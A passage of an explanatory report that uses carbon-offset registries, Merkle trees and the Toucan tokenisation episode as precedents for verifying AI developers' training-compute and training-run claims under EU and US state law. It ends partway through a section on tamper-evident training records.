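# Carbon-offset registries as a precedent for verifying AI developers' compute and training claims

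## Carbon-offset registries, and what AI developers report

A carbon-offset registry is an organisation that issues carbon credits and runs a database recording who owns them and when an owner uses them. Each credit certifies that a project has avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, for instance by protecting a forest or capturing methane from a landfill. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Hardly any buyers inspect the projects themselves, so the trade depends on monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV), in which a project developer measures and reports a quantity and an outside auditor checks the report.

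Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on those models and the dangers they pose. The EU also requires them to report how much computation went into the models. A regulator cannot determine this by inspecting a finished model. Carbon registries have spent about two decades recording and checking claims that outsiders cannot easily verify. They have used ledgers, satellites, field crews and auditors, with mixed results. Some of these methods may suit AI, though some of the failures may recur there.

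### The life of a forest credit

Suppose a company wants to earn credits by protecting a tract of tropical forest that farmers are clearing. It starts from a methodology approved by a standard-setting body such as Verra or Gold Standard. A methodology is a rulebook for calculating the effect of one type of project. It specifies which stores of carbon count (trunks, roots, perhaps soil), how to sample them, and how to estimate the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project. If the company concludes that farmers would have cleared 1,000 hectares a year, and that clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the baseline is 400,000 tonnes a year.

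The developer sets this out in a project design document. An audit firm, known as a validation and verification body, validates the plan at the start and verifies the results later. During the project, the developer monitors it, typically using satellite images to measure forest loss and sample plots to estimate the carbon in each hectare. If farmers cleared 200 hectares in the first year, emissions were 80,000 tonnes and the apparent saving is 320,000 tonnes. The developer then deducts, say, 20,000 tonnes for clearing that the project displaced to neighbouring land. The auditor reviews the data, usually visits the site, and signs a statement that the saving was 300,000 tonnes.

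The registry then issues the credits. It holds back perhaps 15 percent in a common reserve against fire and later clearing, and places the other 255,000 in the developer's account. Each credit has a serial number that identifies the project and the year of the saving. If the developer sells 10,000 credits to a trader, who sells them to an airline, the registry moves those serial numbers between their accounts. When the airline retires the credits, the registry permanently marks the numbers as used, and nobody can sell or claim them again.

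In practice, institutions divide the work less neatly. The World Bank's *Ecosystem Governance for Carbon Markets Infrastructure* (2025), a guidance note developed with registries, exchanges and standard setters, reports that practitioners use "register", "issuance registry" and "transaction registry" for the same thing, and that several bodies often perform the same function. It also identifies a conflict of interest, because project developers often choose and pay their own auditors.

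Satellites and sample plots can support the 200 hectares and the 400 tonnes in this example, but the 1,000 hectares can't be measured because it describes a year without the project, which never happened. If the true figure had been 500, the project should have received 85,000 credits instead of 255,000, yet the images, plots and serial numbers would have looked the same. Researchers have found this kind of over-crediting in real forest projects.

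### Offsets and emission allowances

"Carbon market" also covers cap-and-trade, a different arrangement. A government limits the total emissions of certain industries and gives away or auctions a matching number of allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions. After each year, the operator of a power plant must surrender one allowance for every tonne the plant emitted, and must buy more if it runs short. In the EU's system, which began in 2005, operators either measure the gas in the stack or calculate emissions from the fuel they burned, and an accredited verifier checks the annual figure.

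Counting a plant's emissions doesn't require estimating what would have happened otherwise, because good instruments on the site can measure them. The incentives are also reversed, since a forest developer gains by overstating a saving, whereas a plant operator gains by understating emissions or leaving a source out of the report. A cap-and-trade authority therefore needs records of every source, while an offset registry can safely ignore forests whose owners never applied for credits.

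### Training runs and training compute

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set these weights in a training run, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. For each batch of text, software compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually follow the main run with shorter ones for fine-tuning on selected examples and for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software scores the attempts, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

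Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 of these a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that. At that lower rate, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^26 in under ten months. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the training compute of the most advanced models close to 10^27 FLOP. Running a finished model to answer users' questions, called inference, also takes computation on much the same hardware, but it does not count as training compute.

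Regulators took an interest in training compute because it gives some information about a model before anyone has tested it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using it. More compute has tended to mean more capable models. Developers can estimate the figure before a run begins. Outsiders, such as the company that owns the data centre, could in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. And since compute costs money, a threshold mainly affects the richest developers. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that the link with capability is weakening, because better algorithms get more from each operation, developers train models on text that other models produced, and some recent models gain much of their ability by computing for longer when they answer. They recommend using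 thresholds to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability.

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act makes the most direct use of the figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's online text of *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, so notice can come before training ends. According to the Act's recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce, lawmakers thought this workable because large runs need so much planning, including reserving chips, that a developer knows the total in advance. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. A developer may argue that its model is harmless despite the compute, and the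 Commission may designate a model that it discovers the developer has not reported. The Commission must also keep a public list of the models in this class, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Developers whose models cross the compute threshold must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft, so a developer near the threshold has a reason to undercount its compute.

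Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires it to include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, the design of the training process, the type and origin of the data, and known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it must also include a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results. The annex covers most of what a verifier would want documented. But a developer that does not know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute. An energy figure estimated this way will always agree with the compute figure, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

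American law has developed at state level, and of the California, New York and Illinois acts, only California's is in force in December 2026. That act, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its transparency reports and audits begin in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

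The three laws closely resemble one another. According to DLA Piper (2026), all three require developers to publish transparency reports and a safety framework, a written account of how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.

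None of these laws requires a developer to state its training compute, even though that figure determines whether the law applies. The developer calculates the figure itself, and no official routinely receives it. New York's transparency report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, but the Act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as its contents. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed requires nearly the same transparency report, and California's is similar.

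Each of these regimes therefore starts from a self-report, but they differ in the powers to check and enforce it. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when the documents it has received are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office's access can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The regulation does not name records from the cluster that trained the model, but its list is open-ended and the Commission can demand documents separately. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the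 EU AI Office Actually Have?*, developers that supply incomplete or misleading information face fines.

California and New York rely on penalties for false statements and missing reports. Illinois goes further and will require an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair for safety procedures, but the audit may not cover compute claims. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor must check compliance with the Act's framework requirements. An auditor could do this without measuring the compute used in any training run.

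### Who has compared AI with carbon markets

Joel Christoph makes the analogy most fully in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026. He starts from the premise that climate policy made progress once governments had a measurable quantity to regulate, and that AI has an even better one in compute. Because compute is "metered, logged and billed" and cloud companies already track its use to the hour, he argues, regulators could verify it much as they measure emissions at a smokestack.

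On this basis Christoph proposes tradable permits. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they use, multiplied by a factor that independent evaluations would set. With invented figures, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 10^26, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating, and revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries.

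Christoph names several limits. Compute is not the same as harm, and carbon markets suffered for years from excess permits and questionable offsets. Developers might split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Relying on invoices poses a further problem. A cloud company's invoice is good evidence because two parties with opposed interests both keep a copy, but Google and some other leading developers train models in their own data centres, where no customer receives a bill. Even a genuine invoice shows only hours of chip time, not how many operations the chips performed or whether they were training a model or serving one. The multiplier would also need to be verified, because a flattering evaluation would be worth money.

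Bornstein and Bedi aim instead to reduce energy use and help universities and small companies compete. Their cap covers only inference; they reject a cap on training as harsh and damaging to research. Each company i would receive free allowances, in units of power, according to the formula A_i = O_i × B × C_i, where O_i is the company's output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power that an efficient company needs per FLOP, and C_i is an adjustment that the regulator can raise or lower. Efficient companies could sell their spare allowances.

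A short proof supports the scheme. Let a company using x FLOP suffer a performance loss of 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant, and pay a cost of a per FLOP. It minimizes the sum of the two at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can also buy or sell the right to compute at a price b per FLOP, the best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller because every operation now also uses up a right that the company could have sold. The size of this reduction depends on the price b and not on the company's allocation, which affects only how much the company buys or sells. The proof also assumes that x is known, but the proposed framework only sets the benchmark, distributes the allowances and opens the market, with no step for measuring how much compute a company actually used.

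Both proposals are modelled on cap-and-trade. Christoph's article mentions offsets only as a warning. Bornstein and Bedi describe credit programmes, in which companies earn credits for emitting less than a baseline, but choose a cap instead. The idea of a registry for AI has a separate origin. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national databases that would record each advanced model's training compute, data and evaluation results, and it took its precedents from the registration of medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials.

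Cap-and-trade is the right model for reporting the amount of training compute. Compute is an actual quantity, like the tonnes a plant emits, so no baseline is needed to define it. An AI developer facing a threshold also has the same motive as a plant operator to underreport. Erben and colleagues therefore separate checking that a declared amount is correct from checking that no runs have gone undeclared. Offset registries offer little help with undeclared runs because they never had to search for missing entries.

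In other respects, offset registries are a closer precedent for AI than power-plant monitoring is. A power plant is a fixed, licensed site with a known fuel supply, and its flue gas reveals little that the owner needs to keep secret. Forest projects are scattered and remote, and the people who know the most about them profit from the claims. Registries had to build a chain of evidence from these projects to distant buyers, using serial numbers, satellite images, sample plots and hired auditors, and in some cases recording the results on blockchains. A training run is also hard to reach, and it is even harder to observe than a forest, because the same chips can be used to train a model one day and serve customers the next, and the owner of the building guards the details.

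### Three claims to test

A developer's reports contain three kinds of claim that an outsider might want to verify.

- **How much compute a training run used.** This is a single number, and it decides which laws apply. The EU asks for it, and the American states leave it with the developer.
- **How the developer trained the model.** A developer may state that it kept certain dangerous material out of the training data, or that a particular sequence of runs produced the model now on sale. To check this, someone needs a record of the data, the code, the settings and the order of events, and some assurance that nobody rewrote the record afterwards.
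- **What the safety evaluations showed.** Testers may report that a model could not help a novice make a pathogen, or that it did not deceive its operators. Such a result depends on the choice of tests and on how hard the testers tried. It is also the claim most like a forest baseline, because it reaches beyond what anyone observed, to what the model would do under other conditions.

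## Blockchain ledgers in carbon registries

When an airline retires a credit, the registry changes an entry in its own database, and everyone else trusts the registry not to alter it later. Companies and public bodies have proposed keeping carbon records on blockchains instead, so that outsiders can check them. Blockchains rely on hashing, which also works in an ordinary database.

### Hashes, chains and Merkle trees

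A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and finding two pieces of data with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computation. Someone who has kept a document's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy is identical to the original.

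A registry can use hashes to protect a running log. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2, which contains the hash of entry 1. If somebody rewrites entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 2. Updating entry 2 to match breaks the link with entry 3, and so on to the end of the log. An outsider who has noted only the latest hash can detect the change. But checking a single old entry against that hash means working through every later entry.

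A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised, makes the check much shorter. Suppose a registry holds four credit records. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| A | Credit 001, held by a trader | 7c1e |
| B | Credit 002, held by a trader | 03ba |
| C | Credit 003, retired for an airline | e95d |
| D | Credit 004, held by the project developer | 48f2 |

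The registry joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, which gives b210. It does the same with C and D and gets 6fa7. It then joins b210 and 6fa7 and hashes the result, which gives 91cc. This last value, the root, depends on every character of all four records, and the registry publishes it.

To prove that record C is in the database, the airline needs the record itself, two other hashes (48f2 and b210), and their positions in the tree. A checker hashes record C to get e95d, combines e95d with 48f2 to get 6fa7, and then combines b210 with 6fa7 to get 91cc. If 91cc matches the published root, record C was in the database when the registry published it. The checker learns nothing about who owns the other three credits. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof needs about 20 hashes for a million records and about 30 for a billion.

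Suppose an employee changes record C from "retired" to "held by a trader" to sell the credit again. The hash of C changes, so the hash of the pair C and D changes, and so does the root. Anyone who kept the old root, 91cc, can see that the database has changed, and the airline's old proof still shows what record C used to contain. Honest sales would change the root too, so a registry should log events, such as "credit 003 retired on 4 March", and never overwrite them. It can then prove, with another short list of hashes, that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

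This works only if someone outside the registry keeps a copy of the root. If the employee controls the only copy, he can alter the record, recalculate the tree and replace the root. A blockchain addresses this by keeping copies on many computers. It groups entries into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block, and the computers follow a consensus rule to agree on the next one. Anyone can run one of these computers on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, while a permissioned blockchain admits only approved organisations. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that automatically transfer or issue tokens when certain conditions hold.

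### Double counting and silent edits

Registries mainly worry about double counting. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets minimum standards for credits, distinguishes three forms of it, according to *Blockchain and Carbon Markets* (Baiz, 2024). Double issuance means that two credits exist for the same tonne. Double use means that two buyers use the same credit because someone sold or retired it twice. Double claiming means that two parties, typically a country and a foreign buyer, both count the same reduction towards their targets. A shared ledger helps much more with some of these than with others.

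| Problem | What a shared ledger can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Double sale | Reject a transfer by someone who no longer holds the credit | Private contracts made outside the ledger |
| Double retirement | Reject a second retirement of the same serial number | A copy of the credit on a different ledger |
| Silent edits | Make any change to past entries visible | Somebody has to keep old roots and compare them |
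| Double issuance | Bring the entries of several registries together for comparison | The same project under two names or two sets of boundaries |
| Double claiming | Show who retired the credit, and for whom | Claims in national accounts and company reports |

Like a blockchain, an ordinary database with unique serial numbers prevents double sales and double retirements within one registry. Double issuance is harder to prevent because it usually involves two registries. If a developer enrols the same forest with both, each will issue valid serial numbers, and hashes won't reveal the overlap, so someone has to compare the maps and dates.

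Countries deal with double claiming through their emissions accounts. When Verra and Gold Standard released a shared reporting tool in 2026, Verra explained that the Paris Agreement requires a country that authorises credits for use abroad to make a "corresponding adjustment". In effect, the country adds the sold tonnes back to its own reported emissions. A ledger can supply the figures, but a government has to make the adjustment.

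### The oracle problem

A ledger preserves whatever someone enters, true or false. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem, after "oracles", the people, sensors or services that supply a blockchain with outside data. If the forest project in the earlier example claimed twice the true rate of clearing, a blockchain would still give each of its 170,000 surplus credits a unique serial number, an unbroken ownership history and a valid Merkle proof.

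Sorensen (2023), in *Tokenized Carbon Credits*, a technical survey of blockchain-based credits, points out that transactions on a chain must correctly govern the asset outside it. Whether they do depends on contracts and law. Under its registry terms of use (2026), Verra recognises only the account holder named in the registry or in a sub-register it has approved, and it does not guarantee even that holder's legal title. Someone could therefore indisputably own a token but have no claim to the underlying credit that Verra would accept.

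### Registry databases today

Verra, which describes its carbon programme as the world's largest, keeps its records in a database it controls. Its terms let it reverse a transfer, or remove credits from an account, after a report of error or fraud. Retirement is irrevocable, although the holder has six months to request small corrections, such as to a misspelt name. If Verra finds that it issued too many credits for a project, the developer has to replace the excess, even after selling it. A registry needs powers like these because accounts get hacked and auditors make mistakes, but outsiders have to trust Verra to use them properly.

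Verra's move in July 2026 to a registry platform run by S&P Global, the financial data company, showed how much outsiders take on trust. According to Verra's guide to the new registry (2026), the public total of issued credits rose because the new site displays old issuances, and matching cancellations, that earlier public reports had left out. Verra says the underlying totals did not change. Web links to individual retirements stopped working, so a company that had cited one as proof now has to point to a row in a new table. For older audits, Verra listed the last auditor named on the project's page, who may not have done that audit.

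Nothing suggests that Verra altered anything improperly. But outsiders could check its statement about the totals only against copies of the database they had happened to save, which would have lacked the records the old site did not display. If Verra had published a daily root covering all its records, an auditor with access to them could have confirmed that every one survived the move. Verra would also have had to keep the originals, because converting a record to a new file format changes its hash.

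Other registries are also replacing their systems. Gold Standard has announced a new registry designed to connect with trading platforms. ACR (2026), an American registry, reports that its parent organisation now uses a service launched in June by Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Each registry still runs its own system. Broekhoff, Patnaik and Conley (2026) note that these systems are not interoperable and that the programmes behind them have different legal definitions, audit requirements and information security. They argue that common infrastructure would lower costs and help the market grow.

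### The Climate Action Data Trust

The most prominent attempt to use a blockchain across carbon registries is the Climate Action Data Trust (CAD Trust), which the World Bank, the government of Singapore and the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) launched in December 2022. Registries send it metadata describing their projects and credits in a common format, and CAD Trust combines these on a blockchain-based platform and makes them public. The credits stay in their original registries. Registries take part voluntarily and keep their data and existing functions, according to IETA's *How the Climate Action Data Trust might help* (2024).

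According to the World Bank's *Climate Action Data (CAD) Trust*, the combined data make it possible to identify risks of double counting. An analyst could check whether different registries list projects with the same location and dates. CAD Trust can help detect double counting, but it cannot stop a registry from issuing credits.

The World Bank's *Building an End-to-End Digital Ecosystem for Carbon Markets* reports that the organisers of the Climate Action Data Trust (CAD Trust) tested a prototype with the blockchain company Chia Network, then opened a public dashboard in December 2023 with data from four registries, Bhutan's national registry and the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism. Gold Standard, the second-largest registry, has since joined, according to Green.earth's *Gold Standard joins CAD Trust to boost carbon data accessibility*. The Straits Times' *Singapore-backed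 platform CAD Trust boosts transparency, covers 85% of carbon credit market* reports that the dashboard had received 730,000 visits and that the organisation was looking for new funders. Climate Action Data Trust (2024) said that it relied on grants, which allowed it to provide the data for free.

Most of the difficulty in a project like this is agreeing on what the data fields mean. If one registry records the year a tree grew and another records the year an auditor approved the claim, putting both on a blockchain won't make them comparable. Several groups are working on this separately from any ledger. The G20's finance working group asked for a common data model for carbon credits, and S&P Global's *Carbon Data Open Protocol (CDOP) Coalition Unveils Open Source Data Model* (2025) describes an industry effort to extend that model with the detail registries, rating agencies and investors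 need.

### The tokenisation boom of 2021 and 2022

CAD Trust leaves the trading of carbon credits to the registries. In October 2021 an organisation called Toucan began moving that trading onto a blockchain by letting holders turn Verra credits into tokens that anyone could buy and sell without a registry account.

Toucan called the process bridging. A holder of Verra credits first created an empty token on Polygon, a blockchain related to Ethereum. The holder then retired the credits in Verra's registry, entering a code in the "beneficiary" field that pointed to the blockchain, and added the credits' serial numbers to the token. Toucan checked that the two records matched, then activated the token. The holder could split it into smaller tokens, which still carried the original project's details, and deposit these in a common pool in exchange for Base Carbon Tonnes (BCTs). BCTs were interchangeable,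 whichever project had produced the credits.

This made BCTs easy to trade but also rewarded people for depositing the worst credits the rules allowed. According to *Zombies on the blockchain* (Badgley and Cullenward, 2022), an analysis for the research non-profit CarbonPlan, credits from renewable energy projects sold for $1 to $2 in mid-2021. BCTs traded at $5 to $8 when they appeared later that year. Anyone who bought a $1 credit and bridged it could make several dollars, while bridging a $10 credit would lose money.

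KlimaDAO, an online collective, issued a cryptocurrency called KLIMA and backed it with a treasury of carbon tokens, which it said represented more than 17 million tonnes. The price of KLIMA briefly passed $3,000, then fell to $100 by mid-January 2022 and about $20 by April. Supporters hoped to "sweep the floor" of the carbon market by having blockchain buyers take all the cheapest credits. They thought prices would then rise and developers of carbon projects would invest in better ones.

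Badgley and Cullenward used Verra's public retirement records to identify which credits holders had bridged. By April 2022, the total was over 21.6 million. About 28 percent came from what they called zombie projects, which had no public retirements in the two years before those made through Toucan, or had more than 95 percent of their retirements through Toucan. One was a gas project near Shanghai that supplied more than half a million credits, though nobody had retired any of its credits since April 2013. Another was a hydropower plant in Yunnan that began operating in 2006 and had no retirements before December 2021. It supplied over 2 million credits, roughly a tenth of all BCTs.

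Almost all the credits were also old. At least 84.8 percent came from projects registered before 2013, which the Paris Agreement's rules exclude when countries trade credits from the earlier United Nations mechanism. 99.9 percent came from projects that had started earning credits before 2016, which made them ineligible for CORSIA, the international offset scheme for airlines. A cut-off date is a crude test of quality, and failing it does not prove that a credit is worthless. The zombie projects are stronger evidence of low quality, because ordinary buyers could have used those credits for years but rarely did.

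They also undermine the plan to "sweep the floor" by buying up cheap credits, which only works if the supply is limited. Higher prices brought credits to market that developers might otherwise have written off, and made it profitable for older projects to issue more. Toucan's team made this point on its governance forum and suggested moving the earliest permitted year from 2008 to 2012 or 2014. Badgley and Cullenward replied that this would still admit newer credits from old projects. Toucan had already been forced to restrict credits from destroying HFC-23, a refrigerant by-product. The EU had banned those credits from its own carbon market years before. In both cases, traders found a gap in a simple automatic rule before Toucan closed it.

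Toucan replied that it had tried to remain neutral as an infrastructure provider, but was finding this difficult in a market with so much disagreement about quality. It rejected the claim that digital governance could not maintain standards. KlimaDAO later published a defence of the pooled credits using market data from the firm AlliedOffsets. CarbonPlan (2022) responded that AlliedOffsets had not endorsed the findings, and that the defence showed only that low-quality offsets were cheap on the blockchain.

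None of these problems involved a forged token or a fault in the ledger. Toucan relied on Verra to judge quality, and its smart contracts correctly applied rules that let poor credits in. Badgley and Cullenward did see one advantage in blockchains, which let anyone follow a credit from buyer to buyer. This is usually impossible in a conventional registry.

#### Verra's response

Verra objected because retiring a credit is supposed to use it up, whereas Toucan's process turned a retired credit into a token that someone could sell and retire again. Verra's registry showed the credit as used while the blockchain showed it as available. If the original holder had also counted the retirement against its own emissions, two parties would have claimed the same tonne. Toucan's code in the beneficiary field reduced this risk, but everyone else still understood a retired credit to be used up.

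In November 2021, Verra warned in its *Statement on Crypto* that it took no responsibility for tokens based on carbon credits and that people dealt in them at their own risk. On 25 May 2022, it prohibited the creation of tokens from retired credits (Verra, 2022). By then, Toucan had tokenised 21 million tonnes of credits, an estimated 2.25 percent of the total, according to Ledger Insights' *Carbon credit standards body Verra consults on crypto tokenization*. S&P Global (2022) reported that KlimaDAO criticised what it called a "closed door" approach. Toucan welcomed the announcement. In its *Response to Verra’s May 25th Announcement*, it said that it had always seen the process as a first version, and had required credits to be retired because that seemed the safest way to build it.

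Verra proposed to explore "immobilising" credits instead. This would freeze an active credit in a registry account while the matching token circulated, so that the registry would show where the credit was. The World Bank has designed similar open-source software. The registry marks a credit as tokenised, retiring the token automatically retires the credit, and the holder of a token can exchange it for the original credit. Flowcarbon, a private company, planned a similar two-way exchange in which a separate legal entity would hold the unretired credits, protected from Flowcarbon's creditors. Sorensen found in 2023 that parts of this system were still a proof of concept. These designs keep the registry and the blockchain consistent only as long as the custodian holds one credit for each token.

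Verra consulted on its proposal from August to November 2022 and received comments from 71 organisations and individuals (Verra, *Summary of Public Comments*, 2023), but the work then stalled. In early 2026 China Carbon Neutral Development Group launched 500 million "Carbon Coins" backed by 500,000 Verra credits, each coin representing a thousandth of a credit. Lang (2026) published Verra's reply to questions about the launch in *The launch of 500 million Carbon Coins appears to be inconsistent*. Verra said that nobody had contacted it beforehand and that the coins appeared to break its terms. It also said that it had given tokenisation policy a low priority but had since resumed work on it, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026. Verra's July 2026 terms still forbid account holders to create, market or trade such tokens without its written consent.

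### From sensors to the chain

Toucan put credits on a blockchain after registries had issued them, so its tokens had the same faults as the credits. Other designers record data on a blockchain before credits are issued, including the measurements and audits that a registry uses to calculate them.

Guardian is open-source software for Hedera, a public ledger governed by a council of companies and universities. It turns a carbon methodology into a sequence of digital forms and approvals. The project developer submits monitoring data, an auditor reviews and signs them, and a registry or standard setter authorises the credits. Guardian records a timestamped fingerprint of each signed document on the ledger, so a buyer can trace a credit back to the data and see who approved each step. HBAR Foundation's *Anticipating Davos 2025*, which promotes Hedera, argues that companies facing new climate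 disclosure laws will need greater trust in the data. Guardian can help by showing that nobody replaced a monitoring report after the auditor signed it, but it can't show whether the auditor reviewed the report carefully.

Vaccargiu, Ullah and Gallo (2026), in *A Blockchain-Oriented Software Engineering Architecture for Carbon Credit Certification Systems*, go further and connect meters to the ledger. Their paper is a design for a solar installation with a peak output of 100 kilowatts, with illustrative figures and no results from a working system. Eight meters take readings every second or two and send them by Wi-Fi to two small computers, which store them in files. A third computer collects the files and adds up the plant's output for each minute. It groups the minutes into batches of five, which reduces the number of daily submissions to the blockchain from 1,440 to 288. A smart contract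 then checks that the timestamps and values look plausible, flags odd readings for an auditor, and calculates the carbon saving with two formulas:

energy in kWh = power in watts × minutes ÷ (60 × 1,000)

CO2 saved in kg = energy in kWh × 0.4

If the plant produces 60,000 watts for five minutes, it generates 5 kWh and saves 2 kg of carbon dioxide. The meters measure the energy, but the 0.4 kg per kWh is an assumption about how much carbon dioxide other power stations would have emitted to generate the same electricity. Like the forest project's baseline, it estimates what would have happened otherwise. If the true figure were 0.2, the system would record twice the real saving every five minutes, and nobody could alter those records afterwards. The formula also doesn't establish whether the owner would have installed the panels without the credits.

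The readings can also be manipulated. Until the third computer submits a batch, they are stored in ordinary files that other machines on the local network can reach, and if someone edits a file, the ledger will permanently store the edited version. A meter that signed each reading as it took it would prevent this, though someone could still connect the meter to a different power source.

Vaccargiu and colleagues propose a carbon-credit ledger on Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain shared by the energy producer, the certifier and approved auditors. They chose it partly because Ethereum would cost €500 to €2,500 a year. In their account of certification, an accredited verifier checks the savings before the credits go on sale through standards such as Verra or Gold Standard. This is more realistic than the claim in their introduction that smart contracts can remove the need for verification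 agents and registries. A small solar plant in a sunny region might generate 130,000 kWh a year and earn about 52 credits. At the $1 to $2 that renewable credits fetched in 2021, these would bring in roughly $50 to $100, so even the cheapest ledger would do little to make the credits profitable once the owner had paid for an audit.

### One keeper or several

The case for a blockchain is strongest where several organisations need a common record and none will let another keep it. Gold Standard might reasonably hesitate to depend on a database that Verra could edit. Countries have more reason to hesitate, because the Paris Agreement has each track its own reductions, with considerable freedom in how. On a jointly held ledger, each participant can add its own entries, nobody can secretly remove another's, and the record survives if one participant closes down. CAD Trust fits this description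 fairly well.

The argument for a blockchain is much weaker within a single registry. A blockchain's consensus rule settles which of two conflicting transfers came first, but the registry that issued the credit can already do this. Verra could keep its present database, log every issuance, transfer and retirement, and publish the log's new Merkle root each day. Auditors, regulators and rival registries would save the roots and check that each day's log contained the previous day's. Credit owners would receive Merkle proofs with their retirement certificates. A dishonest registry might give different roots to different people, but they could expose this by comparing the roots they received.

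Such a log would leave evidence if Verra made an improper change, though it would not prevent the change. That evidence is more useful against a named organisation with contracts and a legal address than against anonymous traders. The log would also suit the corrections that registries have to make. To reverse a theft, Verra would add a second entry returning the credits, and both entries would stay visible. On a public blockchain, a token's designers have to build in the power to reverse transfers beforehand, and holders then have to trust whoever controls that power.

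An ordinary database can even combine data from several registries. CarbonPlan's free database, OffsetsDB, covers seven registries and 2.6 billion credits, and by some estimates its original five registries account for 98 percent of the market (Badgley, Banihirwe and Martin, 2026, *Welcoming Isometric and Cercarbono to OffsetsDB*). Users have to trust CarbonPlan to copy the data correctly, but they can check it against the registries' own sites. The team had hoped to add three or four more registries in the latest update but had to leave some out because they were less willing to provide their data, a problem a blockchain would not have solved.

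## Tamper-evident records of training runs

An AI developer's account of a training run normally consists of internal files that the developer can edit at any time. Hash chains and Merkle trees can make such edits detectable, as they could for a carbon registry's database. In both cases, they can show that a record has not changed since someone published its hash, but not that it was accurate to begin with. Anyone who relies on a training record also needs to know that the chips performed the computation it describes and that it leaves out no data, steps or runs.

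A training run's record is easier to verify than a forest's. Nobody can replay a year in the forest to see what would have happened without the offset project. But a training run is a computation, so anyone with the same inputs and suitable chips can repeat part of it and compare the results.

### Building the record

Suppose a developer plans to train a model in 100,000 steps. In each step, the chips process one batch of text and adjust the weights once. Before starting, the developer publishes commitments to the code, the settings, the initial weights and the training data in the order the run will use it. A commitment is a hash of an item combined with a secret random number. The hash prevents the developer from substituting a different item later, and the random number prevents outsiders from checking a guess at the item's contents by hashing the guess. If the commitment to the training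 data is a Merkle root, the developer can later prove that one document was in the set without revealing the others.

Every 100 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint containing the current weights and the state of the optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far to adjust each weight. The developer then logs the step number, the batches used since the last entry, a commitment to the checkpoint and the hash of the previous entry. When training ends, the developer publishes the last hash and a commitment to the finished weights. The data, code, settings and checkpoints make up the training transcript, which stays private, while the commitments are public.

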